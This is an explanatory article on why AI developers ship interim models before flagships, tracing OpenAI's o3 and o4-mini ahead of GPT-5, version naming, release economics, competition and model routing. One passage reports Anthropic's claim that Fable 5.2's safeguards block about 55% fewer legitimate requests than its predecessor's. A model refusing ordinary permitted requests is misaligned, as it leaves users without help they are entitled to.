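# Interim releases before flagship language models, and what their timing shows

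## What an interim release is, and how o3 and o4-mini came before GPT-5

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually release other models between major versions, or flagships. A flagship is the model a developer presents as its main new generation or its most capable offering. An interim release is any model the developer makes available after one flagship and before the next, whatever its version number. It might be a cheaper model for everyday use or one that tries out a new way of training. Because interim releases are more frequent than flagships, they are the source of much of what outsiders know about the pace of the technology, but their order and dates also depend on many other factors.

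The best-known case comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 4 April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "change of plans" on X. OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini within a couple of weeks, and its flagship, GPT-5, "in a few months". TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* (2025) quotes his three reasons. OpenAI had found that it could make GPT-5 "much better than we originally thought", it was finding it harder than expected "to smoothly integrate everything", and it wanted enough computing capacity for the "unprecedented demand" it expected.

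OpenAI had two lines of models at the time, and GPT-5 was supposed to integrate them into one product. Models in the GPT line answered at once, while those in the o-series were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use more tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, so each answer takes more computing.

### From the first showing of o3 to GPT-5

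OpenAI had shown o3 to the public on 20 December 2024, three and a half months before the change of plans, at the end of a run of daily livestreams. Simon Willison, a software developer who live-blogged the event, noted scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition of 56.7% for o1-preview (the first model in the series), 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3. Only safety researchers who applied for access could try o3. According to VentureBeat, Altman expected a small version, o3-mini, by the end of January and o3 itself "shortly after that".

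OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule on 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), but did not follow it with the full o3. On 12 February, Altman published a roadmap in which he wrote, "We will no longer ship o3 as a standalone model" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Instead, o3 would become part of GPT-5, a system that combined much of the company's technology. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally, would come first and be its last model without step-by-step reasoning. Asked when the two GPT models would arrive, Altman answered "weeks / months".

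Altman said he wanted to make things simpler for users, who had to choose from a long menu of models that he said OpenAI hated as much as they did. According to Futurism's *Hasty Reversal*, OpenAI executives had only recently spoken of a full o3 launch in February or March, so Altman was withdrawing a product that was perhaps weeks away. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, described the roadmap as positive spin on "a major retreat". *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) reported Marcus's remark alongside earlier press accounts that OpenAI's next big model was late and over budget.

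OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, fifteen days after the roadmap. On 4 April, 51 days after the roadmap, Altman announced a change of plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* compared the new plan with the old one, under which OpenAI would have released o3 to the public only as part of GPT-5. This time OpenAI met its near-term date, releasing o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, twelve days after Altman's post and 117 days after it first showed o3.

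The o3 that customers received in April also differed from the version in the December charts. OpenAI's posts of 20 December, which LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024) reprinted, called the tested model "an early version", and Altman said in April that the company had been able to "really improve on what we previewed". The December scores therefore can't be assumed to describe the April product.

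In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) called o3 and o4-mini its smartest models to date. They replaced o1 and o3-mini in ChatGPT the same day for individual and team subscribers, and a week later for business and university customers. o3-pro, a variant that runs longer on each question, was due "in a few weeks" and arrived eight weeks later, on 10 June. At the end of the launch post, OpenAI said it was combining the reasoning of the o-series with the conversational manner and tool use of the GPT series. GPT-5 followed on 7 August, 125 days after the change of plans and 113 days after the full o3 went on general sale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the new model became the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5.

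### How far the three reasons hold up

Altman was explaining a delay to paying customers, and the reasons he chose made the delay look good: the product would be better, the task was ambitious, and a great many people would want the result. In the full wording, given by TipRanks, he spoke of "a bunch of reasons" and began with "the most exciting one", so he was ranking them by appeal and did not claim that the list was complete.

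The promise of a better GPT-5 is the hardest to check, because only OpenAI knew how good it had expected the model to be. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed o3 while writing 50 to 80% fewer output tokens, and that its answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error. These are the company's own figures, and they compare GPT-5 with o3. Testing Altman's claim would require comparing it with the GPT-5 that OpenAI could have shipped in May.

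The system that OpenAI called unified in August still had a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router (a component that picks which of them handles a request). OpenAI put off merging the two models into one to "the near future". This is further evidence that integration was difficult, but not proof, since OpenAI may also have found two models cheaper to run than one.

TechRadar took Altman's remark about capacity as "clearly" referring to outages in the preceding days, when millions of new users had come to try ChatGPT's image generator. Altman was talking about future demand for GPT-5, so the link to the outages is TechRadar's inference. It is a reasonable one, since OpenAI had run short of chips when it launched GPT-4.5 five weeks earlier.

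All three reasons explain why GPT-5 would be late, but not why o3 would go on sale by itself. The explanation Altman left implicit is that o3 was nearly ready, OpenAI had been advertising it since December, and it would otherwise have sat unused for months until GPT-5 came out. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, attributed the release to OpenAI's wish to stay at the front of the field, a motive Altman's post does not mention.

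### From a training run to a public model

Whether a company can release one model while holding back another depends on how it makes them. Development follows a fairly standard series of stages, and a model can be delayed at any of them.

Training a language model begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. During pretraining, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment that they can test, train further or release. A pretraining run can take longer than planned because chips fail or arrive late. It can also finish on time but produce a model that is not enough of an improvement to justify its running costs.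 The developer then has to decide whether to sell it, train it further or drop it.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model afterwards. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's judgements of its answers. Reasoning models get more reinforcement learning, on problems where a computer or a person can check whether the result is right. OpenAI says it increased the computation for this reinforcement learning by another factor of ten with o3 and still saw clear gains. It is hard to say when such a model is finished, because a team can nearly always get a slightly better checkpoint by training a little longer.

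Then the developer tests what the model can do and what harm it could help with. Some of these tests determine whether the developer can release the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the safety document for that model, OpenAI rated risk in four areas after its protective measures had taken effect, and could deploy only a model that scored "medium" or lower in each. GPT-4.5 scored medium on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low on cybersecurity and autonomy.

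As safeguards for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI rebuilt its safety training data to teach the models to refuse certain requests, and added a separate model to monitor conversations. In a trial with human testers, this monitor flagged about 99% of the conversations about biological risk. GPT-5 went through 5,000 hours of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with partners that included government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. In practice, evaluation and safeguards overlap, and developers return a model to post-training after a bad result, so these stages can repeat.

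Next, the developer has to prepare to serve the model, which means running it to answer users' requests (also called inference). The developer has to set aside chips, make the model run efficiently on them, set a price and decide how many requests each customer may send. A model can pass every test and still be too expensive to offer widely. GPT-4.5 came close to that. OpenAI called it very large and compute-intensive, told developers that it was no replacement for GPT-4o, and wrote on launch day that it had not decided whether to keep serving the model to them long term.

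In a limited preview, only selected users can use a model, while general availability opens it to ordinary customers. Staff may have used it for weeks or months by then, which is called internal deployment. A model's release lag is the time from its first internal use to its general availability. OpenAI released o3 117 days after first showing it, but the release lag was presumably longer because it starts at first internal use. OpenAI's launch post doesn't give that date, so outsiders don't know the lag.

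A developer can get a usable model out of this process early in several ways. It can post-train one base model differently to make several products. It can also freeze a checkpoint partway through post-training, test it and add safeguards, and keep training the original. The o3 that OpenAI showed in December may have been such a checkpoint, though the company's posts that day described it only as "an early version". Or the developer can distil a large model, using it to train a small one that is cheaper to serve. OpenAI described o3-mini as a faster, distilled version of o3, and it reached customers eleven weeks before o3 did. A product that combines several models, as GPT-5 does, can also be delayed because the parts may be ready before the combination is. The developer can then sell the parts, which is more or less what OpenAI did in April 2025.

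### Three practices that share a name

People in the field use "staged release" for at least three practices, which lead to different conclusions about what a developer already has.

The phrase became familiar in 2019 with GPT-2, an ancestor of the models discussed here. In February, OpenAI published only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It had the full model from the start but released it last to have time to watch for misuse.

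The phrase now more often means opening the same model to more groups of users over time. GPT-4.5 went first to developers and to subscribers of Pro, ChatGPT's most expensive individual plan. OpenAI scheduled the Plus and Team plans for the following week and business and university customers for the week after that. The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025) reported on 5 March that all Plus subscribers had it. GPT-4.5's release can therefore be dated to 27 February or 5 March, depending on whose access one counts.

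o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 are different models, each with its own training and design choices. A developer can release the earlier models in such a series before the flagship is finished, and by Altman's account GPT-5 was unfinished when o3 and o4-mini came out. An interim release is therefore poor evidence that a developer is withholding a stronger, complete model, although that conclusion would have been correct for GPT-2's staged release.

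Developers often release a series of models while widening access to them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra, its September 2026 flagship, first to customers in its Daybreak programme, with other subscribers to follow. On 7 October OpenAI announced that "GPT-6" was rolling out to ChatGPT users around the world. By then the name also covered two cheaper models, Sol and Luna, so the announcement did not necessarily mean that everyone had Astra.

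### Version numbers

The developer chooses the labels, and no outside body checks them. Altman acknowledged this in March 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI had other important things to release before "a GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that", a remark Nolan quoted a year later. Some labels have nothing to do with technology. There is no o2 because O2 is a mobile phone brand of the Spanish company Telefónica. Quartz quotes Altman's explanation, which also cited OpenAI's tradition of being "really, truly bad at names".

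The version numbers also don't follow the order of release. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, after GPT-4.5. The "o4" in o4-mini suggests a successor to o3, but the two came out together, and o4-mini was the weaker model overall. No full-size o4 was among the models that GPT-5 replaced. For a while, ChatGPT offered both o4-mini and 4o, which belong to unrelated lines.

OpenAI's version numbers do not reliably rank its models by ability. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%, while o3-mini, a small model released a month earlier, scored 79.7%. On the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini 87.3%. GPT-4.5 did better on a set of freelance programming jobs, scoring 32.6% against 10.8%. OpenAI published these figures and presented the two models as products of different methods.

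Which models a new name replaces can be equally arbitrary. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* reports that the GPT-5 system card treats GPT-5's reasoning model as the successor to o3 and its fast model as the successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI could have sold the same two models under invented names such as o5 and GPT-4.6, and the public would have counted one fewer flagship.

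The table lists OpenAI's main language models from GPT-4 onwards, leaving out image and voice products. Its dates from July to October 2026 come from OpenAI's list of releases.

| Date | Model | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Flagship |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Interim; cheaper, accepts longer inputs |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Interim; handles text, images and sound |
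| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | Interim; first reasoning models |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Interim; full release |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Interim |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Interim; limited preview at first |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Interim; aimed at developers |
| 16 April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | Interim |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Flagship |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Interim |
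| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Interim |
| Before July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Interim |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Interim |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Flagship |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Cheaper models of the same generation |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Update of Sol |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Fast model for operating computers |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | New top model, and update of Sol |

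GPT-5 came almost 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came about 13 months after GPT-5. The shorter gap does not by itself show an acceleration, because OpenAI decided which model would get the next whole number. In September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, justified the 6 by calling Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He may be right, but his company sells the model, and an outsider would need test results to establish the claim.

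Recent version numbers have also advanced at different rates within one generation. Sol went from 6 to 6.1 in a week and then to 6.2, while Astra went straight from 6 to 6.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* therefore compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra and the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. A higher number does not always mean a stronger model. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price, which implies that it was somewhat weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol, which is about level with the original GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, ranked first on that index with 65.

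The terms "interim" and "flagship" are somewhat loose. When OpenAI released o3, it described it as its most powerful reasoning model, and someone who hadn't heard of GPT-5 could fairly have called it the flagship. It counts as interim because OpenAI had already named GPT-5 and said that o3 would come first. The table lists no announced successor to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a flagship for now because it is OpenAI's most capable model. If a GPT-7 follows, people will probably remember Astra as an interim model.

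## Why developers ship an interim model instead of waiting

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, giving customers something new while they waited for GPT-5. But a launch takes engineers, testers and chips that could have gone into the flagship. A short formula illustrates this trade-off, using invented numbers; it doesn't come from any developer.

Suppose an interim model is g points better than the current product on some scale of usefulness, and goes on sale at date t1. The flagship is G points better than the current product and is due at t2. Launching the interim model costs K and delays the flagship by d months. Each point of improvement is worth v to the developer per month that customers have it.

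Between t1 and t2, customers have g points they would otherwise have gone without, a gain of g(t2 − t1) point-months. During the delay they have g points when they could have had G, a loss of (G − g)d. Once the flagship is out, customers have the same product under either plan. Launching the interim model therefore pays if

v[g(t2 − t1) − (G − g)d] > K

If g = 3, G = 8 and the wait is four months, the interim model gains 12 point-months, and each month it delays the flagship loses 5. A one-month delay leaves a net gain of 7, so the interim launch is worthwhile if it costs less than 7v. If the launch cost nothing, the developer would break even at a delay of 2.4 months. With a weaker interim model, at g = 1, the break-even delay falls to about 17 days. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of interim releases, because a late flagship may also delay the generation after it.

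Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to test the condition roughly for o3. The index gives o1 142.7 points, o3 147.1 and GPT-5 150.0, so g is about 4.4 and G about 7.3, measured from o1. GPT-5 followed o3 by 113 days, which already includes any delay o3 caused, so the condition (with K at zero) becomes 113g > Gd. Selling o3 was therefore worthwhile if it delayed GPT-5 by less than about 68 days. Only OpenAI knows the actual delay, and an index point is not a unit of revenue, but 68 days looks like a comfortable margin.

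### Why another version is cheap to make

K and d can be small because a developer can post-train the same base model repeatedly. A pretraining run ties up a large cluster of chips for months, and the developer pays for most of it before having anything to sell. Another round of post-training reuses a base model that is already paid for, and each further release spreads the cost of pretraining over more products.

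Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used less than a tenth as much computation to update its V3 model over nine months as it used to train V4-Pro. The estimates are 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, 3.6 × 10²⁴ for V3.1 in August, 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2 in December and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek developed the later V3 models from the V3 base, so their estimates appear to include the computation used for earlier versions. If so, the updates between March and December added about 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

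Those updates also raised DeepSeek's index score by almost 10 points, while V4-Pro added only 3 more. This comparison overstates the advantage of post-training. V3.2 reached its score by reasoning at length before it answered, which the March model did not do, so part of the improvement costs money every time someone uses the model. V4-Pro was also the first of its line, and its updates were still to come. The estimates also leave out salaries and failed experiments, and post-training is getting more expensive, as it did with o3.

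A developer can save even more by selling one model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic vets organisations that want Mythos. Developers can also reuse training methods. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna in much the same way as GPT-6 Astra, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, and put them on sale 19 days after Astra.

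### What customers get

The gain from an interim release (g in the formula) need not be greater ability. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.1 at 149.8, slightly below GPT-5, but OpenAI still released it, with a warmer tone and a choice of personalities for ChatGPT.

Often the improvement is a lower cost. Artificial Analysis spent $6.24 per task running GPT-6 Astra and $4.00 running GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mynavi News. OpenAI had cut its price per token by 20%, and the newer model also generates fewer tokens for the same job. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost $4 per million input tokens, down from $5 for Opus 5. Engadget described that month's models from Anthropic and OpenAI as offering similar performance to their predecessors for less money.

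Customers don't always notice when an interim model is more capable. Willison had early access to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and used it over a weekend for a large reworking of one of his software tools, changing 39 files in two days. When his access ran out before he had finished, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He still thought Opus 4.5 was an excellent model, but concluded that everyday coding was a poorer test of a new model than he had expected. This is one programmer's experience on one project.

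Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, went further in February 2026. He argued in IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* that much of the recent progress was in the tools around the models, and that the models themselves were only incrementally better. IBM sells such tools, which gives him an incentive to think so. If he is right, g is small for many interim releases, and a developer should delay its flagship only very briefly to ship one.

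### Rivals and release dates

Competition raises v, because an improvement matters more when customers can switch to a better product. If v were higher throughout, an interim release would be worthwhile at a larger K, but the break-even delay at K = 0 would stay at 2.4 months because v cancels out. If instead a rival has just taken the lead, and a point of improvement is worth twice as much before t2 as after it, the break-even delay doubles to 4.8 months. It then becomes rational to accept a long delay in the flagship in order to have something to sell now.

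Altman described this kind of reaction openly in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that alarmed American technology investors. The Hill quotes his post on X, in which he called R1 impressive for its price, found it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised, "we will pull up some releases." It is unclear which releases he meant. o3-mini came out four days later, but on a schedule set in December. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) guessed that he meant the full o3. If so, OpenAI did not keep the promise, since o3 went on sale later than first planned. The post is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to respond quickly, but it does little to show that the company managed to.

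GPT-5.2 is a better-documented case. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. He told employees to put off adding advertisements to ChatGPT and work on improving the models, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote that he had reportedly paused other projects and moved teams to speed up development. On 5 December The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the month but had moved it forward to the 9th because of pressure from competitors (reprinted in techyes' *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*). OpenAI released the model on the 11th.

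Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, confirmed the code red but denied that it had sped up the release, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025). *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports a narrower denial, that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. Simo also said that OpenAI had been working on the release for months, which is surely true, because GPT-5.2 appeared only 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, too short a time to plan, train and test a model from scratch.

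Google therefore can't have been the reason OpenAI made GPT-5.2, but it may well have been the reason for the release date. Almost a week ahead, The Verge predicted that date to within two days, which suggests its source had seen the schedule. Its claim about the earlier plan therefore carries some weight against Simo's denial. The same story noted that OpenAI's release dates often change because of development problems, a lack of server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks.

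Some OpenAI employees reportedly asked for GPT-5.2 to come out later so that they could improve it, according to a TechCrunch report reprinted in aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. This would have meant a later t1 in return for a larger g. With the invented numbers above and no effect on the flagship, a two-week wait that raised the gain from 3 points to 3.5 would yield 12.25 point-months instead of 12. That difference is so small that a little urgency is enough to favour the earlier date. OpenAI had reason to hurry, as the same TechCrunch report says the code red came amid falling ChatGPT traffic and worries about losing consumers to Google.

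In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within the hour, according to IBM. OpenAI must have finished and tested its model beforehand, so at most it could have timed the release around Anthropic's.

November 2026 was busier still. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for software developers, lists these releases:

| Date | Developer | Models |
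|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Releases had become so frequent that some were bound to fall close together, so the timing in the table doesn't by itself show that companies were replying to one another, although TecAdmin writes that OpenAI "answered" the others. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the year up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. Of the 44, 30 came from OpenAI's three rivals. Even if every company had picked its dates at random, a little under half of OpenAI's launches would have followed a rival's by a week or less. Google had also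 begun a preview of Carbon for cyber defenders in late October, so 10 November was only the date of its general release.

Prices are better evidence of a reaction, because a company can change them overnight. Anthropic cut Fable from $10 to $8 per million input tokens. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* notes that this made it cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, the same prices Anthropic charged for Fable 5.2. Google was selling Carbon for $2 and $10, an introductory price that it planned to double on 1 December.

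OpenAI had lost ground since September. Mynavi News notes that Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Carbon had overtaken it on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6.2 Astra passed Carbon by two points but did not pass Fable 5.2, and OpenAI advertised narrower wins instead. For example, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. That comparison leaves out nine tasks on which a substitute model took over from Fable 5.2.

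### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, a developer that held back an interim model for four months would see two or three new leaders before its flagship arrived.

Epoch counted the lead as having "changed hands" whenever a new model took first place, even if the same company made both models. Three of the six longest leads passed from one OpenAI model to another. o1-mini led for 96 days before the full o1 replaced it, and o3-pro led for 58 days before GPT-5 did. GPT-5 then led for 61 days, until OpenAI made GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher, available to developers. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, however small, and says that several leads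 would be somewhat longer if it ignored differences within the margin of error.

The Decoder interprets these figures as a sign of fiercer competition, and also notes that the jumps have become smaller as well as faster. Interim releases can produce that pattern even if the underlying pace of improvement stays the same. Two companies that each improve by 10 points a year will swap the lead once or twice if they release annually and far more often if they release every month. Because the leads are short, a customer who wants the best model has to look again every couple of months, and a developer has to consider this when deciding whether to wait.

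### Learning from use, and speeding up the race

OpenAI has another argument for frequent releases, a practice it calls iterative deployment. The developer releases each stronger system in turn instead of saving several improvements for one big launch. Real users find faults and uses that a laboratory would miss, and the developer can deal with them while the system is still relatively weak. Schools, employers and governments can also adapt to a series of smaller changes. In the formula, lessons from these releases would increase G, or even make d negative if they led to an earlier flagship release.

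Anthropic reasons similarly about its products. In November 2025, after the company's third major launch in two months, its product leader Scott White told CNBC he was excited by "the feedback loops that we're generating" from so many releases (reprinted in Newsio, 2025). He gave no example in the interview of a change Anthropic had made as a result.

An interim release can correct a problem that users found in the previous flagship. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many subscribers complained that they had lost a friendlier model, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and described it as warmer by default.

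Fable 5.2 is another likely case. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that the model's safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than those of Fable 5.1, and Goel reports its claim that they protect just as well. Developers learn which harmless requests their safeguards block largely from customers whose requests are blocked. But both claims are Anthropic's own, and the improvement could have come from internal tests. To show that frequent releases make models better or safer, a developer would have to publish what it learned from users of one model and what it changed in the next.

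The main objection to iterative deployment is that every release also puts pressure on rivals. Altman's reaction to R1 and the code red at OpenAI are both consistent with this. The code red may have affected more than the launch date, since Altman reportedly moved staff from other projects to model development. Competitors can also train their own systems on a public model's answers. The Hill reported that OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had "improperly distilled" its models in this way, though Altman seemed relaxed about the practice ("Whatever, that's fine"). Anthropic was less relaxed by November 2026, when, Goel reports, it said that Fable 5.2 had its strongest protections yet against distillation.

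A defender of frequent releases can reply that big launches also provoke rivals, perhaps more than interim ones do. Malay Mail traces Google's effort back to the arrival of ChatGPT, which caught the company off guard three years before Gemini 3. Nobody has observed the same industry with and without interim releases, so the size of their effect can only be judged, not measured. It probably depends largely on what the interim model adds. Engadget remarked that Anthropic and OpenAI were launching new models in September 2026 after a lot of talk about slowing down. Those models mainly offered existing performance at a lower price, so they gave rivals more reason to cut prices than to rush out a more capable model. A release like GPT-5.2, rushed out to catch up with a stronger competitor, is harder to defend on these grounds, especially if people inside the company wanted more time.

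### What frequent releases cost users

Switching to a new model creates work for developers. Some older Claude models let them turn off step-by-step reasoning, for example, but Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers. It also returns an error if a program forces it to use a particular tool, which TecAdmin lists as a change to watch for, and Anthropic advises developers to leave out three common settings that control how varied the answers are. None of this is difficult to fix, but a program may stop working after the switch, and someone has to find out why and then check that the new model's answers are still good enough.

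Developers can delay switching to a new model only until the company retires the old one. According to TecAdmin's list of dates for the end of 2026, Anthropic scheduled the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November, 14 months after its release, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5, o3 and several of their variants for 11 December. GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months and o3, the interim model, for almost 20. o3 stayed available after many of its successors had stopped being the newest product, and it is due to shut down on the same day as GPT-5, the flagship that replaced it. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available for at least a year.

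Google chose a gentler method for Gemini 2.5 Pro, planning to redirect requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Existing programs should keep running, but a different model would produce the answers, and a customer who missed the notice might first learn of the change from odd results.

People who use the models through an app have less work to do when a model is replaced, but they also have less control over when it happens. Gemini 4 Neon replaced Argon for subscribers to Google's paid plans on 18 November, 36 days after Argon's release. Choosing a model is also harder when the options keep changing. Anthropic tells customers to start with Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, although Mediasat notes that Fable 5.2 beats it on nearly every test Anthropic ran. Google has replaced the names Pro and Flash, which at least hinted at which model was bigger, with the names of chemical elements.

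Most of these costs aren't included in the developer's K. OpenAI pays to launch a model, but its customers pay to rewrite and retest their software, and those costs affect OpenAI's decision only if they drive some customers away. When every major competitor releases and retires models at a similar rate, switching saves customers little of this work. Developers therefore have reason to release more often than their customers would choose, even when each new model is an improvement.

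## Merging separate models into one product

One of Altman's reasons for delaying GPT-5 was that OpenAI found integration harder than it expected. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's attempts, but other developers have described how they tried to combine the same kinds of model, and some have published scores from before and after the merge.

GPT-5 had to do the work of both GPT-4o, which answered quickly and handled text, images and sound, and the slower reasoning models. It also had to include tools such as web search and voice. According to Neowin's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5, but releasing o3 and o4-mini soon*, free users would get GPT-5 at a standard level of intelligence, Plus subscribers a higher level, and Pro subscribers a higher level still. OpenAI therefore had to control both whether the product reasoned and how much.

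Chat models and reasoning models are hard to combine partly because chat models are trained to please people, while reasoning models are trained to get checkable problems right. Training a model in one skill can make it worse at another, which Xiaomi calls the "see-saw" effect in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

Answers with reasoning are also much longer than answers without it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen team that can answer either way. On AIME mathematics problems, it averaged about 11,400 tokens and got 63% right with reasoning, compared with about 4,100 tokens and 24% without. A combined product is slow and expensive if it reasons too often, but gets hard questions wrong if it reasons too rarely.

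### Choosing a model for each request

In August 2025 OpenAI kept the models separate and put a router in front of them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, the router sends each request to either the fast model, gpt-5-main, or the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools it needs and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". Users who reach their usage limit get a mini version of each model.

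Developers who build on OpenAI's models bypass this router and directly call the reasoning model or one of two smaller versions of it. The name GPT-5 therefore covered five models, plus a Pro setting that gave the reasoning model extra computation. Willison called the version in ChatGPT "a weird hybrid that switches between different models". Paying customers could also bypass the router from the first day by choosing "GPT-5 Thinking", which OpenAI kept in their menu.

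Routing doesn't require retraining either model, so neither loses any skill. But the router has to judge how hard a question is before any model has tried to answer it, and a hard question can look simple. OpenAI keeps training the router on how often users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often the answers are correct. Only the last measures accuracy directly. If users are happy with a wrong answer from the fast model, their approval counts as evidence that the fast model was good enough.

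To illustrate misrouting with invented numbers, suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are easy and 200 are hard. The fast model costs 1 unit per request and the reasoning model costs 10. Both get 95% of the easy requests right, but the fast model gets 40% of the hard ones right and the reasoning model gets 80%. An imperfect router sends 10% of the easy requests to the reasoning model and 30% of the hard ones to the fast model.

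| Routing | Cost in units | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2,800 | 920 |
| Imperfect | 2,980 | 896 |
| Everything to the fast model | 1,000 | 840 |
| Everything to the reasoning model | 10,000 | 920 |

The imperfect router wastes 720 units on 80 easy requests and saves 540 on 60 hard ones, so the total cost rises by only 6%. But the easy requests gain no accuracy from the extra reasoning, while the hard ones lose 24 correct answers, which raises the number of wrong answers from 80 to 104. A company that watched only its computing bill would hardly notice the router's mistakes. It would even have some reason to tolerate sending hard requests to the fast model, since each one saves money.

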